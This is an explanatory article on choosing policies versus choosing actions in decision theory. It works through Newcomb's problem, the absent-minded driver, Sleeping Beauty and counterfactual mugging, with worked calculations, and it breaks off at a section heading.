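# Choosing policies versus choosing actions in decision theory

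## Actions, policies and the prior over environments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. On the usual account, the agent uses what it has learned to work out which available action has the best expected result, and takes that action. Alternatively, before learning anything, the agent could choose a complete rule for every situation that might arise, picking the one with the best expected result, and then follow it. In ordinary problems both procedures lead to the same behaviour, and textbooks use them interchangeably. They lead to different behaviour when an agent forgets where it is, or when someone else can predict what it would do, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what the agent should do in these cases.

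### A medical decision

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an illness that one in ten similar patients has. The doctor can first run a test, which comes back positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. Treatment helps ill patients but has side effects. The doctor assigns each outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 100 (best): 0 for leaving an ill patient untreated, 50 for treating an ill patient, 80 for treating a well patient, and 100 for leaving a well patient untreated.

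The test result is the doctor's *observation*, which in decision theory means all the information an agent has when it acts, including its memory of earlier steps. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every observation the agent might have. With two possible results and two possible actions, the doctor has four deterministic policies: always treat, never treat, treat only if the result is positive, and treat only if it is negative.

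An *environment* is a full description of how observations and outcomes arise, given what the agent does or would do. (What the doctor would do makes no difference in this example, because an illness does not respond to the doctor's intentions, but it matters a great deal when the environment contains a predictor.) There are two possible environments here. In the first, the patient is ill, the test has a 0.9 chance of coming back positive, treatment leads to 50 and no treatment leads to 0. In the second, the patient is well, the test has a 0.2 chance of coming back positive, treatment leads to 80 and no treatment leads to 100. The *prior over environments* consists of the probabilities the doctor gives them before seeing any result, which are 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

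The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of the utilities it can lead to, each weighted by its probability. The columns below show the four possible cases with their prior probabilities. For instance, the probability that a patient is ill and tests positive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Policy | Ill, positive (0.09) | Ill, negative (0.01) | Well, positive (0.18) | Well, negative (0.72) | Expected utility |
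|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if positive | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Always treat | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 77 |
| Treat if negative | 0 | 50 | 100 | 80 | 76.1 |

*Policy selection* means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior and then acting on it. A doctor using this method adopts "treat if positive", which beats "never treat" by less than a point. When the result arrives, the doctor follows the policy without further calculation.

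In *action selection*, the doctor waits for the result before choosing. The doctor then *updates*, replacing the prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on the result, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A positive result has a total probability of 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the probability of illness after it is 0.09/0.27, or one third. Treating is then worth 50 × 1/3 + 80 × 2/3 = 70 and not treating about 66.7, so the doctor treats. After a negative result, the probability of illness is 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%. Not treating is then worth about 98.6 and treating about 79.6, so the doctor does not treat. These are the same actions that the policy "treat if positive" prescribes.

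A positive result only just justifies treatment. Treating is better only when the probability of illness exceeds 2/7, about 28.6%, and a positive test raises it from 10% to 33%. With a slightly worse test, "never treat" would be the best policy, and the doctor who updates would stop treating at exactly the same point. This agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Weighting the two updated values, 70 and 98.6, by the chances of a positive and a negative result gives 0.27 × 70 + 0.73 × 98.6 = 90.9 again.

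### Why the two methods agree

Write s for an environment, o for an observation, π(o) for the action that policy π assigns to o, and U(s, a) for the utility of taking action a in environment s. The prior expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_o P(o|s) U(s, π(o)).

The probability of s and o together is P(s) P(o|s), and it is also P(o) P(s|o). Putting the second expression in place of the first and summing over observations on the outside gives

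EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_s P(s|o) U(s, π(o)).

The inner sum is the expected utility of the action π(o) after updating on o. The term for o depends on no other part of the policy, so changing what the agent would do after a negative result does not affect the term for a positive result. Because the terms vary independently, the whole sum is largest when each term is largest, and the positive constant P(o) does not affect which action is best. A policy that takes the action with the highest expected utility after updating on each observation is therefore a best policy. Conversely, a best policy must take such an action at every observation with positive probability, since replacing a worse action with a better one would raise the total.

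There are two small exceptions. When actions tie, the methods may select different ones. When P(o) = 0, updating on o is undefined because it would require dividing by zero, and what the policy prescribes at o does not affect the prior expected utility.

All of this is widely accepted. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present the two calculations as alternative ways to find an optimal decision rule, "ex post" by maximising under the updated probabilities and "ex ante" by maximising over whole rules. In practice, updating saves work. With ten possible test results and three possible treatments, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies to compare, but updating requires evaluating only thirty pairs of result and treatment.

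### What the proof assumes

The rearranged formula is so short that its assumptions are easy to miss. There are four.

- The chance of an observation does not depend on the policy. P(o) and P(s|o) stand in the formula without any π. If someone sends a message only to agents who would react to it in a certain way, then changing π(o) also changes how often the agent sees o.
- The payoff after an observation depends only on the action taken there. The formula has U(s, π(o)) and not U(s, π). Counterfactual mugging breaks this assumption: a predictor pays out after one fall of a coin only if the agent would have handed over money after the other.
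- No observation recurs within one run. The sum counts each run once, under the single observation at which the agent acts. The absent-minded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next, may meet the same observation twice, and then one π(o) governs two decisions.
- Utilities stay fixed and enter by expectation. The doctor who reads the result cares about the same outcomes, to the same degree, as the doctor who made the plan, and values a gamble at its probability-weighted average.

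A *policy-dependent environment* is one that violates either of the first two conditions because observations or payoffs depend on what the agent would do in situations other than its current one.

The ban on recurring observations still allows problems with many steps. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy for such problems as a function from the whole history of actions and observations to the next action. A history only grows, so an agent with a full memory never meets the same one twice. The chance of a later observation may now depend on the agent's past actions, but the agreement still holds because the agent remembers those actions. It can be shown by working backwards from the final decisions. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, describe this technique, which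 economists call folding back or rolling back a decision tree. The method is to find the best choice at each final decision, replace that decision with the value of its best choice, and repeat with the shorter tree until only the first decision is left.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still wants to follow its best advance plan when the time comes to act. The agreement proof shows that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent wherever the four assumptions hold. A simple way to lose this property is to have utilities that change over time. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent with a sliding horizon, which at every step cares about a fixed number of steps ahead. Its plan today ignores the step just past its horizon, but tomorrow it will care about that step and may want to change the plan. An agent with a fixed, finite lifetime does not have this problem.

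An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can plan one choice and then prefer another when the time comes. For example, an agent might prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Suppose a lottery comes first, which gives the agent nothing with probability 0.89 and lets it choose between these options with probability 0.11. Planning in advance, the agent compares an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people who would take the certain million prefer the 10% chance here. This pattern goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. Such an agent plans to gamble but wants the certain million if it gets to choose. An expected-utility maximiser cannot do this, because the lottery multiplies both sides of its comparison by 0.11, just as P(o) multiplies each term in the proof.

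Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned the observation into a theorem. He uses "consequentialism" for the condition that the best choice at a decision point does not depend on the tree containing that point. Together with consistent behaviour in decision trees, this condition implies the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change which of them the agent prefers. With continuity added, expected utility follows. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected consequentialism. As Gul and Lantto report his argument, an agent without expected-utility preferences has no reason to accept it, because for such an agent a risk that it bore and escaped is still relevant to what it should do next. Machina's agent remembers the 89% chance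 of nothing and goes through with the gamble. It stays dynamically consistent, but it no longer chooses as it would if it had faced only the remaining options from the start. Selecting actions by updated preferences therefore differs here from selecting a policy, even though the case involves no predictor or lapse of memory.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still reaches the opposite conclusion and counts Allais-type preferences as irrational. His trees allow only strictly positive probabilities because no consequence would count as regrettable if zero probabilities were allowed. This reason is close to the one for the P(o) = 0 exception above.

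Gul and Lantto illustrate a middle ground between the two positions with an example. A commuter finds two plans equally good and better than all others: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If the commuter can decide what to do in each kind of weather separately, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good. Gul and Lantto prove that, for consistent agents with continuous preferences that favour better prospects, combining optimal plans in this way always gives another optimal plan exactly when the preferences satisfy "betweenness". This means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between them and any mixture of the two. Some preferences outside expected utility satisfy betweenness, but the best choice at a decision point can still depend on the surrounding tree for agents with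 those preferences, so choosing policies and choosing actions still do not fully agree.

Most of the literature on predictors and forgetful agents keeps expected utility and breaks one of the other assumptions. For those cases, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on what they observe whenever the prescriptions differ. This is because an agent choosing among all policies can always pick the one that amounts to updating, whereas an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. The claim is correct, but it holds almost by definition, because "outperform" here means scoring higher under the prior, which is what policy selection maximises. After the observation, the updated probabilities can favour another action, and the result is no reason to keep scoring by the prior. The literature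 calls agents *updateless* if they evaluate choices by the prior even after an observation, and whether an agent should be updateless needs a separate argument.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

A separate dispute in the same literature concerns what it means to ask what would happen if the agent took a given action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable *predictor* has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. In general, a predictor is anything in the environment that acts on a forecast of the agent's action or policy.

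Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent weighs each outcome by the probability that the action would bring it about. It does not change its beliefs about things the action cannot affect, including the contents of the opaque box. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever that box holds, so the agent takes both boxes.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent treats its action as evidence and weighs each outcome by its probability conditional on that action. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

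*Functional decision theory* (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function that the agent computes. The agent considers what would follow from each possible output. In this reasoning, everything else that depends on the same function, including a predictor's simulation of the agent, varies along with the action. An FDT agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

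Let s be the contents of the box. CDT ranks actions by Σ_s P(s) U(s, a) and EDT by Σ_s P(s|a) U(s, a), so they differ only in whether the probability of s can depend on a. This difference matters even if the predictor is barely better than chance. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett calculates that for these payoffs EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. In a 2009 survey of philosophers cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

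One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Barnett reports a reply from the philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT. Joyce argues that a theory of rational choice must evaluate options from the agent's position, and an agent in front of the boxes knows that nothing it does can change what is in them. Barnett accepts that the appeal to riches fails as an argument but still one-boxes, because the agent also knows, from that position, that the forecast tracks its choice.

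EDT also has problem cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent holding a kitten would enjoy petting it, and petting cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one. The evidential agent therefore gives up a harmless pleasure, while the causal agent pets the kitten. An agent following FDT would presumably pet it too, since a parasite, unlike a predictor, does not base anything on the agent's decision function. FDT thus appears to do well both where EDT does and where CDT does, but Barnett raises a difficulty. A function has exactly one output for a given input, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, not a philosophical one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that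 no fully satisfactory account of such "logical counterfactuals" existed.

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent has only one observation to act on, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and policy selection alone doesn't settle whether to take one box or two. The answer depends on how the problem describes the box's contents. Two-boxing wins if the contents are part of the environment and have a fixed probability, while one-boxing wins if the environment is a predictor that fills the box in response to the kind of agent it faces. Barnett makes the same point about the "states" in the standard formalism: they are supposed to describe whatever lies outside the agent's control, but the theories disagree about how far that control extends.

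The two questions interact once an agent acts more than once. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT then splits into two theories, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to detect and remove the parasite before it meets any kitten. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it goes to the doctor. But an agent that considers its whole policy knows it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and decides not to pay for the doctor.

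CDT does not split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of the agent's future actions gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. This result concerns an agent that has already updated on its history and can intervene only on actions still to come, so it does not imply that a causal agent would make the same choice before and after the predictor's forecast. In one of their variants, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. If the offer comes before the forecast, the causal agent signs, since the contract will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the offer comes afterwards, the agent declines it and takes both boxes, so its choices are dynamically inconsistent.

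Evidential agents fail in a different case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which Everitt and colleagues let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. In the medical example, a free test could never do harm, because the agent could always adopt a policy of ignoring the result, and updating did as well as the best policy. Here the evidential agent refuses to look, even though looking is free, because it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents, and it expects the predictor to have foreseen that. An agent committed to taking one box whatever it saw would lose nothing by looking.

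## One observation met at several decision points

Choosing policies and choosing actions no longer agree when an agent cannot tell one decision point from another, because the same observation can then recur within one run. A similar problem arises when several people receive the same message and reason about it in the same way. In both cases, agents can update correctly and maximise expected utility, yet still do worse than they would have by following their own advance plan.

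### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches an exit, he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

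If he has to plan a definite action, he cannot get home. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would then yield 4 with probability 1/2, or 2 on average, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He wants to change his plan even though his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach a junction. And if he decides that he would also have exited at the first junction, he must be at the first one now, so he should continue after all.

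He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a 1957 proof by Isbell that randomising at decision points can be strictly better only if an observation can recur within a run. If no observation can recur, the expected payoff is linear in each action's probability, so it reaches its maximum when that probability is 0 or 1. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same probability of continuing, p, applies at both intersections.

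Randomising does not remove the conflict, though. Suppose the driver makes 900 trips with the best policy. He reaches the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so three in five of the junctions he sees are first ones. Piccione and Rubinstein use this frequency as his credence, or degree of belief, that he is at the first junction. Suppose that he now reconsiders p, and that his new choice will apply at this junction and at any later one. His expected payoff is

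3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This equals 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3, but it peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3. The driver therefore wants to halve his chance of continuing. If he does so at every junction, his average payoff will be 1 instead of 4/3.

The calculation goes wrong in its second term, which represents 600 visits to the second junction. Over 900 trips, a driver who continues with probability 1/3 would make only 300 such visits. The driver is assuming that he got past the first junction under the old policy and can now exit more often under a new one. But he had the same observation at the first junction and would have reasoned the same way there. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the mistake may be to apply expected utility here at all. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, a state of the world does not depend on the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second junction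 depends on what he does at the first.

Further revision does not lead him back to the best policy. If he adopts 1/3, his credence in being at the first junction rises to 3/4, and then 1/2 looks best. The process settles at p = 4/9, the only policy he would not want to revise in this way. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is lower than that of the policy he chose in the bar.

### Control over one junction

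Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one junction determines only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both junctions. A policy therefore passes their test if following it at one junction is best, given that he also follows it at the other.

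Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting yields 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first junction takes him to the second, where the policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second yields 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

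No other policy passes this test in the driver's problem. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other junction, the advantage of continuing over exiting here is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. The numerator is the slope of V at q, which is zero at the best policy. At any other q, the driver can use the sign of the advantage to tell which way to adjust his policy to improve it.

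Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that a best policy always passes the test when each decision point belongs to exactly one group of indistinguishable points. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample in which that condition does not hold. The condition fails, for example, if a driver recognises the first junction when he is there but cannot tell which junction he is at when he reaches the second.

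The reply doesn't show that a policy is good if it passes the test. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, consider a driver with three identical exits who earns 6 at the third and nothing otherwise. Continuing with probability 2/3 is best and gives 8/9. But always exiting, which gives 0, also passes the test. A driver with this policy knows he is at the first exit, and continuing once would only take him to the second, where he would exit for nothing. He could do better only by changing what he does at several exits, and the test covers changes at only one exit at a time.

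Even in the original problem, indifference is a weak reason to follow the plan. By the driver's own calculation, no alternative is better than randomising as planned, but simply exiting would be just as good.

In their response to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept single-junction control as a reasonable assumption, but not the only one. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. They describe a driver who consults a computer program at each junction. He can type Y to carry out its recommendation or N to replace it permanently with a program that continues with a different probability. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier junction, typing N is worth 1.8 and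 typing Y is worth 1.6.

In this version the driver really can control later junctions, but the new option also changes the best advance plan. If he types N with probability d at each junction, his expected payoff from the start is 4/3 + d/3 − 2d²/3. This is highest at d = 1/4, where it is 1.375. If he had known about the option when planning in the bar, he would have chosen to type N a quarter of the time instead of always typing Y, so the temptation to type N doesn't count against policy selection.

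Other contributors changed the model. Joseph Halpern proposed that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume he is at the first junction. The formula then reduces to V(p) and gives 2/3, but Piccione and Rubinstein found it hard to justify ruling out the second junction. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that a well-formulated problem never has the same observation twice on one path, and replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom might act first. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is the 2/3 policy. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2, more than any driver following a single rule can achieve.

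### Several people with the same evidence

A problem posed by Psy-Kosh, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, produces a similar conflict without any forgetting. An organiser tosses a fair coin and hides the result from ten people. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider"; if it lands tails, nine do. The organiser privately tells the deciders that they have been chosen, and each must say "yea" or "nay" without talking to the others. If they all say "yea", a charity gets $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

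Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $550 and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700, so everyone should plan to say "nay". But the chance of becoming a decider is 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so someone who learns that they are a decider should raise their probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.9. If they assume that all the deciders will answer alike, "yea" is now worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, compared with $700 for "nay". Every decider then seems to have a reason to break the plan, and if they all do, the charity receives $150 less on average.

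Twenty runs, ten with heads and ten with tails, show where the double counting occurs. They produce 10 × 1 + 10 × 9 = 100 deciders, 90 of them in tails runs, so the probability of 0.9 is right. If everyone says "yea", the charity receives $11,000 in total, or $550 per run. The $910 figure is an average over the 100 deciders, and it counts each $1,000 donation nine times, once for each person who helped bring it about. If each decider instead counted only an equal share of the donation, "yea" would be worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, which is the same ratio as $550 to $700.

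A decider could instead follow Aumann and colleagues and treat the other answers as fixed. If the others will say "nay", saying "yea" is worth only $10, because it ruins the donation unless the coin landed heads, so the agreement holds. But if the others will say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. Both unanimous rules are therefore stable, and a decider who considers only their own answer can't tell which is better, though comparing the two rules before the toss shows which one is.

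Unlike the driver's credence at the junction, a decider's credence of 0.9 is not open to dispute, because it is an ordinary probability conditional on an ordinary fact the decider has learned about themselves. The mistake is to combine this probability with the value of a joint decision as though one person had made that decision alone.

### Which beliefs go with which decision rule

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about where, when or who one is in a world that may already be fully described. The usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads. "Halvers"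 say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake, so she has learned nothing about the coin.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains how to extend both views to other problems. A thirder counts visits, so the probability of being at a particular decision point is the chance of reaching that point divided by the expected number of times the observation occurs. A halver counts runs, so the probability of being in a particular run that contains the observation is that run's prior probability divided by the chance that the observation occurs at all. The two rules agree if the observation can't recur within a run.

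Piccione and Rubinstein constructed a losing bet for halvers. In a problem like Beauty's, someone offers a deal at each waking that pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. A halver who considers each deal separately expects to gain five cents and accepts. But this halver accepts twice after tails, and so loses 45 cents per run on average over both outcomes. A halver who realises that accepting now means accepting every time calculates 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $2, a loss of 45 cents, and declines. A thirder who considers each deal separately calculates 1/3 × $1.10 − 2/3 × $1, a loss of 30 cents, and also declines.

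Thirders can go wrong by making the opposite combination. Suppose the deal pays $3 after heads and costs $1 after each tails waking. Accepting every time gains an average of 50 cents per run. A thirder who treats the choice as applying to both wakings calculates 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2, a loss of 33 cents, and declines. This calculation counts the second waking twice, once in the credence and again in the stakes.

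Briggs argued in 2010 that thirders should therefore follow causal decision theory and treat their other choices as fixed, while halvers should follow evidential decision theory and treat the present choice as a guide to what they do whenever the observation recurs. Applied to the original driver's plan of continuing with probability 2/3, the four combinations give these results:

| How the driver assigns credence | What he takes his choice to settle | Result |
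|---|---|---|
| By visits (thirding) | This junction only | Exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so he keeps the plan |
| By visits (thirding) | Every junction | He prefers to continue with probability of about 0.53 |
| By runs (halving) | This junction only | Continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he always continues |
| By runs (halving) | Every junction | The plan is worth 4/3, more than any alternative, so he keeps it |

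In the second row, the driver also revises his credence to match each policy he considers. This raises his preferred probability from 1/3 to 0.53, but it stays below 2/3 because he still counts every trip past the first junction twice. In the last row, he does the same calculation as in the bar. Every trip includes a junction, so observing one rules out no trips and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

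Oesterheld and Conitzer, building on Piccione and Rubinstein, show that in any problem with a single agent, a best policy is stable under evidential theory with halving, and any policy stable under that combination is also stable under causal theory with thirding. Tewolde and colleagues show why causal theory with thirding works. For an agent who uses it, the value of an action equals the rate at which the policy's prior value rises as the action becomes slightly more likely, divided by the expected number of visits. A stable policy is therefore one that no small adjustment improves at first order. Always exiting at the first of three exits is stable in this sense for causal agents. It is not stable for evidential agents, because they can consider a large change at all three exits, such as tossing a coin each time, which is worth 0.75.

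Evidential agents can still get stuck on a worse policy when the decision points have different observations. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent goes left or right, forgets which way it went, and chooses again. Two rights pay 2, two lefts pay 1 and a mismatch pays 0. The agent can tell the first choice from the second, so each choice has its own rule. If one rule is "left", then "left" is also best for the other, and the agent gets 1. This would be true even if two rights paid a million. Under both combinations, an agent with the best policy has no reason to change it, but an agent that starts with a worse one may keep it.

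### How hard the policies are to find

A designer can't always avoid these problems by giving the agent a better memory. Tewolde and colleagues point out that privacy rules may require an AI system to delete personal data, and that developers who test a system in simulation may not want it to know whether it is in a test. A team with limited communication can also count as one forgetful agent. When there are several players, better memory can even do harm. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives two-player games in which giving one player perfect recall reduces both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were.

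An agent that never forgets can find its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. The problem is harder for forgetful agents. Their expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of their actions, as V(p) was for the driver, and any polynomial over such probabilities is the payoff in some problem of this kind. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues used this correspondence to show that deciding whether a policy can reach a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. This holds even if the tree is only three levels deep and the agent makes the same observation at every decision point.

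Policies that are stable under causal theory with thirding are easier to find. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small improvements, finds approximate ones in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. At very high precision there is probably no fast method, but the problem is still unlikely to be as hard as finding the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues add that checking whether a policy is stable is also easy, because it only requires comparing single actions. Policies that are stable under evidential theory are harder to find in general, though a moderately precise search is fast if the number of actions per observation is fixed. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that causally stable policies also exist in every finite game with several players. Some games have no policy that is stable under evidential theory.

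A stable policy that is easy to find may still be a bad one, and deciding whether any stable policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, whichever of the two combinations defines stability. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 61 problems, including simulated tests, searches for particular groups of people under privacy constraints, and randomly generated trees. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. "Regret matching" tracks how much better each action would have done than the current policy and plays actions in proportion to their accumulated advantage. It reached stable policies faster than standard gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and their values were at least as high. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*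 (2025) proves that one variant always converges to causally stable policies in these problems. For large problems, then, policy selection usually means looking for a good stable policy, with no guarantee that it is the best.

### What the driver should believe

The driver in the bar can choose the best policy without asking how likely he is to be at the first junction. One objection to policy selection is that it avoids this question. A driver at a junction who wonders where he is seems to be asking something sensible, and telling him to continue with probability 2/3 doesn't answer his question.

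An updateless agent could reply that the answer depends on what the driver will use it for. Suppose he must state a probability that he is at the first junction, and is penalised by the square of his error. If he is penalised at every junction he reaches, 3/5 minimises his expected total penalty. If he is penalised at only one of them per trip, picked at random, the best answer is 2/3. Someone in the bar can work out both answers from the prior, without any theory of self-locating belief. The same method gives a decider in Psy-Kosh's problem the right odds for a private bet on the coin. A policy of betting on tails whenever one is a decider wins nine times as often as it loses, so policy selection agrees with the updated probability of 0.9 when the bet affects only the person making it.

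In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer considers whether decision problems like these can settle the dispute over Sleeping Beauty. The method is to work out what each credence recommends and then judge the recommendations independently of the credences. The pairing results make this look difficult, because thirding leads to good choices with one decision rule and halving with another. Success at betting therefore doesn't show which credence is right unless there is an independent reason to prefer one of the rules.

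The driver's credence can also mislead him about how much the trip is worth. Adam Grove and Halpern noticed that its expected value is 4/3 when he evaluates it in the bar, but 8/5 when he evaluates it at a junction and counts visits. Suppose someone at each junction offers him 1.5 to abandon the trip. If he plans to refuse all such offers, he will value continuing the trip at 8/5 and refuse this one too. But accepting the first offer would guarantee him 1.5, while refusing them all gives him 4/3 on average. The 8/5 is a correct average over junction visits, and it is higher because only trips that pass the first junction earn anything and the average counts those trips twice.

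Tewolde and colleagues argue that prior evaluation is more suitable for AI systems and teams, although people may care more about their present selves. Prior evaluation also works without updated beliefs at observations that a policy never leads to, while other theories have to stipulate those beliefs. Halpern and Pass take a similar approach in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* for several players, who choose their strategies before the game and commit to them.

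None of this will satisfy someone who thinks there is a correct degree of confidence for the driver even when he has nothing to decide. On that view, penalty schemes and bets only show which number is best to state. Piccione and Rubinstein separated the question of how the driver should act from the question of what he should believe from the start. They thought it obvious that he should commit to the best advance policy, but said they had no firm view about how he should form beliefs at the junction.

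## Observations that depend on how the agent would respond

An agent that acts only once and forgets nothing can still find that its best policy prescribes one action while its updated probabilities favour another. This can happen in policy-dependent environments, where the value of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_o P(o|s, π) U(s, o, π).

In the doctor's formula, these terms were P(o|s) and U(s, π(o)). An agent that updates on o looks for the action with the best results from that point on, ignoring how its response to o affects the probability of o and the payoffs after other observations.

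### Paying after a lost coin toss

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, proposed counterfactual mugging. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The predictor explains these rules and shows the agent that the coin has landed tails.

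Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the agent has seen tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse. Paying cannot cause the agent to receive the prize, and it is not evidence of a prize, because the agent already knows the coin landed tails.

The agent's probabilities are correct. The toss is an ordinary physical event, so nobody disputes the prior of 1/2 or the update to certainty. Over 1,000 tosses, an agent with the paying policy hands over $100 about 500 times and collects $10,000 about 500 times. The updated calculation leaves out the heads tosses because the coin has landed tails, but the agent's response to tails determines what it earns when the coin lands heads.

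Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If it predicts correctly with probability a, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the expected value of the paying policy is 1/2 × a × $10,000 − $50, and that of the refusing policy is 1/2 × (1 − a) × $10,000. Evaluated in advance, the paying policy is better when a exceeds 50.5%.

### Responses that change what the agent sees

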